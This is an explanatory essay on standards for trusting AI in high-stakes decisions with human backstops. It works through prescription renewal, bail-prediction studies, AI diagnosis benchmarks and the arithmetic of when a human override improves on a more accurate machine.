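# Standards for trusting AI in high-stakes decisions when humans serve as backstops

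## What does it mean for an AI to decide with a human as backstop?

Hospitals, courts, public agencies and transport operators use AI systems that make decisions about individual people, or that do nearly all the work of preparing them. Usually a human backstop is there to catch the system's mistakes. This is a person who can stop, correct or take over a decision that the system makes by default. Pilots and nuclear plant operators supervised automatic equipment in this way long before modern AI. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, consider such oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

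Prescription renewal is one example. A patient with high blood pressure has run out of refills and opens a website, where a chatbot asks about her medicines and medical history and looks up the original prescription in a national pharmacy database. If the chatbot finds no problem, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy, and if something needs more attention, it transfers her to a doctor. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes a service of this kind, which Utah began testing in January 2026. Doctors were to review every order at first, and the company's next step is full automation, in which a renewal would go through unless a doctor stopped it.

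### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when its errors can seriously harm someone and are hard to reverse. An error can have one of these properties without the other. A small surgical scar is permanent but hardly matters, while a frozen bank account can ruin a family's month even though a clerk can unfreeze it in a minute. The number of people affected also matters, and it matters more for software than for a professional. A doctor who is wrong about a drug interaction endangers her own patients, but a prescription renewal system with the same error repeats it in every similar request.

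Regulators use much the same criteria. Before the European Commission adds a use to the EU AI Act's high-risk list, *Article 7* requires it to consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether those people can opt out, and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Canadian federal departments have to complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that sorts automated decisions into four impact levels, with more human involvement at the higher ones. An earlier version described the effects of decisions at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual".

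The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* explains that risk under the AI Act combines the probability of harm with its severity. A more reliable machine makes harm less likely but does not make each error less severe, so it lowers the risk without changing the stakes. Adding a human reviewer does not change the stakes either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot move a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement.

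Prescription renewals probably belong in the middle. Most are routine, but missing a new drug interaction can put a patient in hospital.

### Five ways to share a decision

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different set-ups. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, connect it with the remote control of machinery, where an operator receives information from sensors and sends back instructions. They argue that ordinary decision systems contain no such loop and that the phrase mostly makes a product sound safe. It is more useful to ask of any design, as they do, whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for an instruction to act.

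Five arrangements cover most of the ground. Here they are in order of the machine's share, with the prescription as the example.

1. Advice: the machine recommends and the doctor decides. She reads the patient's record, sees the recommendation beside it and writes the renewal herself.
2. Approval: the machine decides and the doctor approves each case. The renewal is ready, but nothing reaches the pharmacy until she confirms it.
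3. Deferral: the machine decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to the doctor.
4. Monitoring: the machine decides every case. The doctor watches the stream of decisions, or a sample of it, and may intervene.
5. Appeal: the machine decides every case, and the doctor looks only at those in which a patient objects.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this one back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry's levels of driving automation follow the same pattern. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps, by the role they leave to the user. That role ranges from an operator who directs everything to an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

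A single scale doesn't show who picks the cases that the person sees. Under deferral, the machine picks them, so a mistake it makes with high confidence never reaches the doctor. Under monitoring, the doctor or a sampling rule picks them. Under appeal, the patients pick them, and patients are far more likely to complain about a refusal than about a renewal they should not have received. An appeals process that handles every complaint correctly can therefore still miss nearly all wrongful renewals.

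A backstop also differs from the people who oversee the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the radiologist who corrects one patient's report from the developer who monitors results across many patients and retrains the model when its performance drifts. Both provide oversight, but only the radiologist can protect a particular patient from an error in the report.

### How approval becomes deciding by default

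Under advice and approval, nothing happens until the person acts, whereas under deferral, monitoring and appeal, the machine's decision stands if the person does nothing. Formally, then, the doctor who approves each renewal still makes the decision, but in practice that can change without any change to the rules.

The AI influences the decision by shaping what the doctor sees. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the company executive Tony Bader observes that by the time a manager approves something, the AI has often ranked the options, summarised the evidence and presented one recommendation as the default. With the prescription, the chatbot has chosen which questions to ask the patient, and the doctor reads its summary of the answers. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new medicine, nothing on her screen shows that the question was missed.

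Approval also takes only a click, while refusal may mean contacting the patient and writing down a reason. And careful checking rarely catches an error. Suppose the system would get 4% of 10,000 requests wrong if nobody intervened (its machine error rate), and the doctor working alone would get 12% wrong. Out of every hundred careful checks, ninety-six can at best confirm the machine's decision. After a few weeks, careful checking looks like wasted time to the doctor, and probably to her manager too. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance among the things that undermine oversight. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, also encourages approval.

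The doctor's catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong decisions that she corrects. If she ends up confirming everything, that rate is zero, and all 400 wrong decisions take effect as they would with no doctor, except that a professional has signed each one. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, because the person has the responsibility but lacks the means to prevent harm. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved design problems for agents that seek a user's consent.

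How much a real service leaves the decision to its AI has to be judged from practice, not paperwork. While doctors in Utah still had to authorise every prescription renewal, a co-founder of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that "the AI is still doing all the work". Yet the doctors disagreed with 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, so they were evidently not confirming everything. Approval remains a real decision as long as the reviewer has the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome, which is what meaningful human involvement means. Canadian rules apply even when a system only assists an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

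### Two kinds of error

A 4% error rate does not show which kinds of errors the system makes. If the renewal system flags requests it classifies as unsafe, a false positive is a safe request that it flags, and a false negative is an unsafe request that it lets through. A false positive delays the renewal and takes some of a doctor's time, although for certain drugs a gap in treatment is itself dangerous. A false negative can do much more harm.

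The number of each kind of error depends on the base rate, the share of requests that really are unsafe. The table shows a hypothetical machine that misjudges 4% of safe requests and 4% of unsafe ones, so it makes 400 errors in 10,000 requests at any base rate.

| Unsafe requests (base rate) | False negatives | False positives | Total flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
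| 100 (1%) | 4 | 396 | 492 | 20% |
| 500 (5%) | 20 | 380 | 860 | 56% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 80 | 320 | 2,240 | 86% |

The machine is equally accurate in every row, but the share of its flags that are correct differs considerably. Where one request in a hundred is unsafe, four flags out of five are false alarms, and a doctor reviewing them may well start to dismiss flags. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes the general rule, known as the false positive paradox, that false positives outnumber true positives when the base rate is lower than the test's false positive rate, even if the test is extremely accurate.

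The false negatives are harder to find. If 500 requests are unsafe, the machine lets 9,140 renewal requests through, of which 20 are unsafe, or one in 457. A doctor who sees only the flagged requests will never see those 20. If she also checks a random tenth of the requests that went through, she will see two of them on average.

The overall error rate can even rank a worse system above a better one. Where the base rate is 1%, a program that renews everything without looking errs in only 1% of cases. That is a lower error rate than the machine in the table has, but the program misses all 100 unsafe requests. The machine prevents 96 of those renewals and raises 396 needless flags, which makes it the better system if an unsafe renewal is more than about four times as bad as a needless flag. That seems clearly true for most drugs, but someone has to make the judgment, because accuracy figures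 don't measure how bad each kind of error is.

Zerilli and colleagues add that base rates are not strictly relevant to their own argument, which needs only the finding that machines outperform people in certain domains. That is fair if "outperform" means making fewer total errors on the same cases, but it is less reassuring if the machine and the person make different kinds of errors. The doctor's 1,200 errors might come almost entirely from excessive caution, and she might let through fewer unsafe requests than the machine does. The machine would then be more accurate, but the doctor would still be safer for a patient with a dangerous interaction.

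### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, though discussions of AI often treat it as the goal. Reliance is something people do, as when a doctor lets a machine's decision stand. A system is trustworthy when it has the properties, above all reliability, that justify relying on it.

The three need not go together. A doctor with sixty renewals waiting may distrust the software and confirm them all anyway. Another may trust it completely and still check every case because her employer insists. A fluent, courteous chatbot can gain much trust without being any more accurate. An organisation may succeed in raising trust while its system stays as unreliable as before, which would leave its patients worse off.

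A better aim is for people to rely on a system only as much as its reliability warrants. Gaube and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" for intervening when the output is wrong and leaving it alone when the system works well. If a person does this well enough, the person and the system together perform better than either would alone, which is called complementarity.

The doctor's reliance on the machine has to match its reliability case by case. If she lets all 10,000 decisions stand, 400 errors remain. If she decides everything herself, there are 1,200. If she knows the machine is wrong 4% of the time and so reverses 4% of its decisions at random, 16 of her 400 reversals will correct an error and 384 will create one. Errors nearly double, from 400 to 768, even though her overall reliance matches the machine's record exactly. Knowing how often the machine fails helps her little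 unless she also has some sign of when it fails, such as a fact about the patient that the chatbot never collected.

### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about human backstops tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether an AI is good enough to decide with a human as backstop depends on how many false positives and false negatives it would produce if nobody intervened, and on how much harm each kind would do. A promise of human review is not a substitute for evidence about these errors, because the reviewer may confirm every decision.

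Judging whether a person improves on an AI's decisions requires evidence from the two working together, showing how many wrong decisions the person corrects and how many right ones they make wrong. The person's accuracy when working alone is not enough, because a doctor who makes more errors than the AI overall may still notice the cases in which it fails.

A hospital may have reason to keep a person involved even if that person does not improve on the machine's decisions, because a patient may want someone who can hear an objection and be accountable for the result. Counting errors does not measure how much that is worth.

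## Do algorithms decide better than the experts they would replace?

In the running example, the machine errs in 4% of cases and the doctor in 12%. Those figures are invented, but psychologists were comparing experts with simple formulas well before modern AI, and the formulas usually did at least as well.

### Clinical against statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered the early results in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert studies the facts, often after an interview, and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines a few recorded facts in the same way for everyone.

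In one study Meehl reviewed, by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors predicted university freshmen's grades after interviewing the students and reading their files. They did no better than a formula that used only the students' rank at school and one aptitude test score. Meehl reviewed about twenty such comparisons, including predictions of parole violations and recovery from mental illness, and found almost none in which the experts were clearly more accurate.

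*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, a much larger count published by William Grove and four colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies from psychology and medicine. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material.

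*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, uses a notation that helps explain why interviews can make predictions worse. An algorithm's prediction is f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts missing from the data, such as signs of remorse, and ε stands for noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner in court. An interview adds to both U and ε. The judge will predict better than a good formula only if the unrecorded facts improve her predictions more than the noise and her own inconsistency worsen them.

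### Bail and the missing outcomes

Sarbin could look up every student's grades, but courts can't check every prediction. Before a trial, a judge decides whether a defendant waits at home or in jail, and much of that decision is a prediction about whether the defendant will come back to court and stay out of trouble. Nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a "label", meaning a known outcome.

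Suppose a court releases 9,000 of 10,000 defendants, and an algorithm would have been wrong about 300 of those released. The other 1,000 stayed in jail, so the algorithm might be right about all of them or wrong about all of them. Its error rate could be anything from 3% to 13%, a range that includes both the machine's 4% and the doctor's 12% in the running example. If the judge jailed defendants for a reason outside the record, they probably would not have behaved like released defendants with the same record.

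Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a way around much of this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using bail cases from New York City. Chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so different judges' defendants should be alike, but some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and have an algorithm pick the ten riskiest, whom it would jail. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released, and court records show what all of them did because the lenient judge had released them. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

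This doesn't help with defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated outcomes under a range of assumptions about how much the judges knew that was missing from the data. They also chose to study bail rather than sentencing. A sentencing judge weighs punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a sentence reveals little about what the judge predicted. The law on bail confined these judges much more closely to the risk of misconduct before trial.

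In a simulation, the algorithm was estimated to do much better than the judges. With the same number of people in jail, crime, which mainly meant failing to appear in court, could have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. No court has tested these estimates by handing its decisions to the algorithm.

The study also shows how the judges went wrong. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as defendants with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Judges also gave the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treating low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous.

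Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions instead of predicting what defendants would do. Even this model did better than the judges at reducing crime. It reproduced their general habits but not their variation from case to case, so inconsistency probably accounts for a good part of the judges' errors.

Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and reached a less sweeping result. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, and found that an algorithm improved outcomes if it took over only where those mistakes occurred. If it took over every decision, whether outcomes improved depended on how one weighed the harm of jailing people against the harm of crime.

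### A trial with a judge in a real court

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, instead analysed a randomised trial they had run in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge can release an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no money, or demand cash bail. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people on nine factors covering age and criminal history. A formula then combines these scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail. The judge saw this recommendation in 948 of the 1,891 hearings, chosen at random.

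Randomisation solves the problem of missing outcomes when the question is whether the recommendation helps the judge. Say there are 1,000 arrestees in each half, of whom an unknown number N would behave well on a signature bond. Randomisation makes N about the same in both halves. If the judge working alone gives signature bonds to 600 of these people, then N − 600 face cash bail needlessly. If the judge with the recommendation gives signature bonds to 610, then N − 610 do. The recommendation has spared ten people, whatever N is. The opposite error, a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves, is visible in the records of both halves.

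In the actual trial, showing the judge the PSA's recommendation made no significant difference to the share of wrong decisions. It changed few decisions of any kind. The judge's choice matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 76% when the judge had.

Replacing the judge with the PSA is harder to evaluate, because the PSA never decided alone in the trial. Where it favoured a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, nobody knows how the arrestee would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results that the data allowed, much as in the example of the 1,000 jailed defendants. They could still show that the PSA alone would have misclassified significantly more arrestees than the judge did, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language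 model also made classification worse, but that paper dates from October 2024, and today's models are much more capable.

The PSA's weakness was mostly that it recommended cash bail too often. In the hearings where the judge wasn't shown a recommendation, the judge required cash bail from 25% of arrestees, while the PSA would have recommended it for 36%.

### Why the bail studies disagree

The algorithms did differ. Kleinberg and colleagues trained theirs on the city's own records with a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The PSA is a points system with weights rounded to whole numbers so that they are easy to add. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most tools in use are closer to the PSA, and they could identify only one court system or parole board, in Pennsylvania, that used more advanced machine learning. But better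 software may not explain everything, since they also report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, perhaps because a criminal record contains so few facts to work with.

The treatment of errors probably matters more. Kleinberg and colleagues held the jailing rate fixed and tested whether the algorithm picked the right people to jail. The Wisconsin analysis evaluated the PSA's recommendations as given, including how strict they were. A tool can rank arrestees by risk better than a judge does and still do worse in the second kind of comparison because its threshold for cash bail is too low.

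The misclassification rate also counts needless cash bail and a missed violent crime as one error each, which puts a cautious tool at a disadvantage, as it did with the prescription flags. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method allows unequal weights, but judges disagree about what those should be, and a lenient judge may predict as well as a strict one.

The New York and Wisconsin results also differ in outcomes and places. The New York estimates mainly concern missed court dates and the choice between release and jail. In Wisconsin, judges chose between two kinds of bond, and some people who had to post cash paid it and went home. A finding that an algorithm beats judges is always about particular judges, and there is no reason to expect those in a mid-sized Wisconsin county to make the same mistakes as those in New York City.

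Other evidence also leaves the question open. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that reports areas under the curve (AUCs) from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who went on to misbehave than to one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tools therefore rank such a pair correctly about two times in three, which is useful but far from a machine that is right 96% of the time. A simulation for Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac suggested that always following the state's sentencing tool would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. Whether that is an improvement depends on the goal, and the legislature had introduced the tool to keep low-risk people out of prison.

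### Diagnosis by AI

Machine learning gains most from rich material such as images and long texts. Medicine has plenty of both, and the recent results look most impressive in diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced new results for the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, alongside a paper in *Science*. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, while physicians with textbooks and online references managed 36%. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

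*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the design. The 304 hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published them for teaching. The system or the physician started with two or three sentences about the patient and had to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file acted as a gatekeeper and released a finding only when specifically asked for it. Earlier tests had usually given an AI the whole case at once, often with a list of possible answers. A second language model graded the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counted as correct, on the reasoning that treatment would stay much the same.

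MAI-DxO is a language model that plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model without the panel focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests.

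Using language models as gatekeeper and grader could favor the AI being tested, but checks by physicians are fairly reassuring. They reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly problematic and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis. When physicians graded a sample of diagnoses themselves, they mostly agreed with the AI grader, and where they differed, they usually thought it too strict.

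In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from search engines, language models and other online medical sources, because the published cases were available online. The 21 participants, all generalists and mostly from primary care, got 20% right. That score is a poor measure of the experts a hospital would be replacing, who can consult references. The 2026 study tested physicians with and without references. EconoTimes reports that references raised their score on the hard cases from 22% to 36%, narrowing the machine's lead from 61 points to 47.

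The physicians still worked alone, however, and the study did not include specialist teams. In ordinary practice, a generalist faced with a baffling case refers the patient to someone else. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. Comparing it with one physician, as they did, may be right for a remote clinic with a single doctor, but it isn't right for a large teaching hospital.

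None of the hard cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure false positives. A system that tended to find rare diseases in everybody would not have been penalized. The emergency cases are a better guide to routine work. They came from a major database of admissions, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). On these cases, the gap between the system and the physicians narrowed from 47 points to 33, mainly because the physicians did better. The system was still ahead, but it was wrong in one case out of five.

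Simulation also removes much of the information a doctor normally relies on. The gatekeeper answers in tidy clinical language, whereas real patients forget, misunderstand or withhold things. If the published case lacked a test result, the gatekeeper generated a plausible one. Physicians could not see how ill a patient looked. The simulation nearly eliminates the unrecorded facts (U in the notation used for judges), which are a person's only advantage over a machine working from the same record. It also does not measure whether patients would have received better treatment or recovered sooner.

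Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) covers a comparison using real patients' emergency department cases, in which the AI also did better. David Reich, chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who was not involved in that work, thought the technology "possibly ready for prime time". But he cautioned that reaching a tricky final diagnosis does not necessarily reflect how care unfolds, since outcomes in real medicine are subtler and more varied. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently. The physicians would then have information that doctors lacked in the simulation.

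### Which decisions favour the machine

An algorithm is most likely to decide better than an expert when people can measure the outcome, such as a student's grade or whether a defendant appears in court. Reoffending is harder to measure because courts record arrests and convictions, not crimes. The number of arrests depends partly on how many police a district has, so a tool trained on arrests will partly learn differences in policing. No later event can show that a punishment was deserved, so even a perfect prediction of reoffending would settle only part of a sentencing decision.

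Quick feedback also helps, because it lets developers find and correct errors before they affect thousands of people. It helps human experts too. In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, people with no legal training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. But they learned immediately after each prediction whether it was right, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people did considerably worse in experiments without such feedback. The machine may therefore owe some of its advantage over working professionals to the fact that professionals seldom find out when they were wrong.

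A formula fitted to past cases is also reliable only as long as new cases resemble them. New cases may differ because of a change in policing, a new disease or a different population. There is too little evidence to say confidently how any criminal risk tool would perform outside the places where researchers tested it.

To decide better than an expert, an algorithm needs a record that contains the relevant facts. One study of overrides found that some judges outperformed an algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details in the case reports that the algorithm lacked. Psychologists' stock example is a formula that predicts someone will go to the cinema because its data don't include his broken leg.

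Prescription renewal looks promising on some of these counts. Knowledge about drug interactions changes slowly, and a pharmacy database records what doctors have prescribed. But harm from a bad renewal may take months to appear, and nobody may connect it with the renewal. The database also won't list a herbal supplement the patient bought at a supermarket.

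## Can it make sense for a less accurate person to overrule a more accurate machine?

A hospital seems to contradict itself if it gives a decision to an algorithm because the algorithm is more accurate, then lets a doctor reverse the result. In the running example, the doctor working alone gets 1,200 of 10,000 requests wrong, while the machine gets 400 wrong. When they disagree and there is no other information, the machine is more likely to be right. An override, in which the person replaces the machine's decision with a different one, therefore seems likely to replace a better decision with a worse one.

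### An impossible task

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that an operator who monitors a computer running an industrial process "has been given an impossible task". Engineers installed the computer because it could do the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check its work. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, taking more factors into account and applying more exact criteria. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator's idea of an acceptable result is a poor standard.

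Making the machine easier to follow may mean using worse methods. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator can check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer makes them by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, and those may not be the best methods available. Having the operator duplicate the computer's work can be even worse. She cited an experiment in which operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well, and the system performed worse with the computer's help than without it.

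Machine learning makes this harder. An operator with enough time could in principle have checked a plant computer's decision against the rules engineers wrote for it, but a system trained on past cases usually has no written rules to check against.

All this is a strong argument against asking a person to redo the machine's work from the same information. But a backstop can leave nearly every decision alone and step in only when she has a particular reason to, and then her average accuracy matters much less.

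### The arithmetic of overriding

The doctor's 12% error rate is an average over all requests, but as a backstop she changes the result only when she overrides the machine. A mistaken opinion that she doesn't act on does no harm, so the relevant figure is how often she is right when she objects.

Take N cases. The machine gets a share e of them wrong, and the doctor corrects a share d of those errors, which is her catch rate. She also has a false override rate, f, which is the share of the machine's right decisions that she wrongly changes. Her review removes N·e·d errors and adds N·(1−e)·f. If all errors are equally bad, it helps only if

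e·d > (1−e)·f

which is the same as d/f > (1−e)/e. In other words, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides. Her accuracy when working alone does not appear in the condition at all.

With e at 4%, the machine makes 400 errors and 9,600 right decisions, so d has to be more than 24 times f for the doctor's review to reduce errors. Suppose she catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its right decisions. She corrects 200 errors but creates 288, so the total rises from 400 to 488. If she wrongly changed 1% instead, she would create 96 errors and the total would fall to 296.

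| Machine error rate (e) | Right decisions for each wrong one | Highest f at which catching half the errors still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7.3 | 6.8% |
| 4% | 24 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |

The more accurate a machine is, the more sparingly its reviewer should overrule it. If the machine errs in 1% of cases and a doctor catches half of those errors, the review reduces total errors only if the doctor wrongly overturns fewer than about one in 200 of the machine's correct decisions. Experiments on human checkers measure how close real reviewers come to this.

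The condition also rules out a natural way of reviewing, in which the doctor judges each request herself and overrides the machine whenever they disagree. Her opinion would always prevail, so the final decisions would contain her own 1,200 errors. If each request has only two possible answers and her errors are independent of the machine's, the two will disagree 1,504 times, and she will be right in 352 of those cases, or 23%.

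She has to pick out the disagreements in which she is probably right. If she overrode the machine in only 300 of the 1,504 cases and was right in 200 of them, 300 errors would remain, a quarter fewer than the machine makes alone. So a less accurate person can improve on a more accurate machine if she can tell her good objections from her bad ones, which is a different skill from being good at the decision.

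### When one error is worse than another

So far each error has counted the same. Let C be the harm that the doctor prevents by correcting an error, and K the harm that she causes with a false override. The condition becomes

e·d·C > (1−e)·f·K

In the example with 200 corrections and 288 false overrides, review does more good than harm if C is more than 1.44 times K. If the machine's errors are all unsafe renewals and the doctor's false overrides only delay safe renewals, C is probably much larger than 1.44 times K. The doctor's review would then do more good than harm, even though it raises the number of errors from 400 to 488.

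When some errors are more harmful than others, a reviewer can also reduce the number of errors yet increase total harm. The machine in the earlier example wrongly flags 380 safe requests, lets 20 unsafe ones through and correctly flags 480 others. A doctor who reviews only the flags clears 200 of the safe requests and mistakenly clears 30 of the unsafe ones. Errors fall from 400 to 230, and her d is about 160 times her f, but unsafe renewals rise from 20 to 50. If each is ten times as bad as a needless flag, total harm rises from 580 to 680 units. A single catch rate doesn't show this, so a hospital has to count each kind of correction and each kind of false override separately.

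The difference in harm also affects how sure the doctor must be before she objects. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses a standard rule for choosing between a safe option and a risky one. If needless caution does harm c₁ and a risk that goes wrong does harm c₂, one should take the risk only when the probability of a bad outcome is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂). With harms of one and ten, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%. A doctor who thinks there is a 20% chance that a renewal is unsafe should therefore stop it, even though she thinks it is probably safe.

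This removes part of the original objection, the assumption that anyone who overrules a machine must think she knows better. The doctor can accept that the machine is probably right and still have good reason to overrule it. But she has that reason only if the machine hasn't already accounted for the difference in harm. If its designers set it to flag every request with a risk above 9%, a doctor who adds her own safety margin accounts for the same danger twice.

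### The broken leg

A reviewer can meet the condition if she has information that the machine lacks. In Paul Meehl's broken-leg example, an equation uses a professor's age, academic field and personality to give a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who heard this would lower the estimate, and they would be right to do so even if they usually predict cinema visits less accurately than the equation.

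The broken leg is a good reason to overrule the equation because the equation lacked that fact, the fact nearly settles the question, and anyone can verify it. An impression that the professor seemed tired is also missing from the equation, but it is weak evidence. Psychologists who followed Meehl warned that experts who are free to make exceptions make too many.

Suppose that in 100 of the machine's 400 errors, the doctor can learn a decisive fact that the database lacks, such as a pregnancy or a herbal supplement that interacts with the drug. She intervenes only on such facts, corrects all 100 errors and wrongly stops 20 good renewals. Her catch rate is only 25%, half that of the reviewer who made things worse, but her false override rate is about 0.2%. Errors fall from 400 to 320, even though she may still be wrong 12% of the time when she decides alone.

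Private information can be more ordinary than a broken leg. A simplified example from McLaughlin and Spiess represents a judge's impressions in court and an algorithm's knowledge of earlier defendants each as a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The outcome is bad exactly when the two numbers add up to at least 1.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the judge and the algorithm will each be wrong in a quarter of cases when deciding alone. Suppose instead that the algorithm recommends jail when its number is above one half and release otherwise. The judge overrules a recommendation of jail only when her own number is below one quarter, and a recommendation of release only when it is above three quarters. Together they are wrong in only an eighth of cases, even though she is no more accurate than the algorithm and never sees its number.

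This benefit disappears if she is afraid to use what she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a judge who expects trouble if she releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and he then commits a crime. If wrongly jailing someone is as bad as wrongly releasing him, she ought to jail a defendant only when the probability that he would commit a crime is above one half. But if she dreads the trouble as much as the wrongful release itself, she will jail him whenever that probability is above one third. She will then jail some defendants even though, having heard them, she thinks they would probably have behaved. An organisation that keeps a person for her private information therefore has to make it reasonably safe for her to act on it.

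### Errors in common

Even without information the machine lacks, a person can help if she makes different mistakes from it. Engineers often protect a dangerous process with two barriers, so that a failure gets through only if both miss it. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) analysed breast cancer screening in this way. A computer marked suspicious features on X-ray images, and a human reader decided whether to recall the patient for more tests.

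Suppose the renewal machine misses 4% of unsafe requests and the doctor misses 12%. If their misses are independent, 0.48% of unsafe requests (4% × 12%) will get past both, or 48 in 10,000. But if the doctor misses 60% of the unsafe requests the machine misses, 2.4% will get past both, or 240 in 10,000. That is five times as many, even though the doctor's overall miss rate is still 12%.

Strigini and colleagues explain that the misses may not be independent even if neither the machine nor the doctor sees the other's answer, because the same requests can be hard for both. For example, 9,000 of the 10,000 unsafe requests might be easy to recognise and 1,000 hard. The machine might miss none of the easy ones and 400 of the hard ones, and the doctor 600 of each. Their overall miss rates would still be 4% and 12%. But the machine would miss 40% of the hard requests and the doctor 60%, so even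 if they worked separately, they would both miss about 24% of these, or 240 requests.

In general, the probability that both miss a case is

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the cases that are difficult for the machine are also difficult for the person. Here it is 1.92 percentage points, the difference between 2.4% and 0.48%. It can be negative if the person is best at the cases where the machine is worst, and the pair then does better than it would if their errors were independent.

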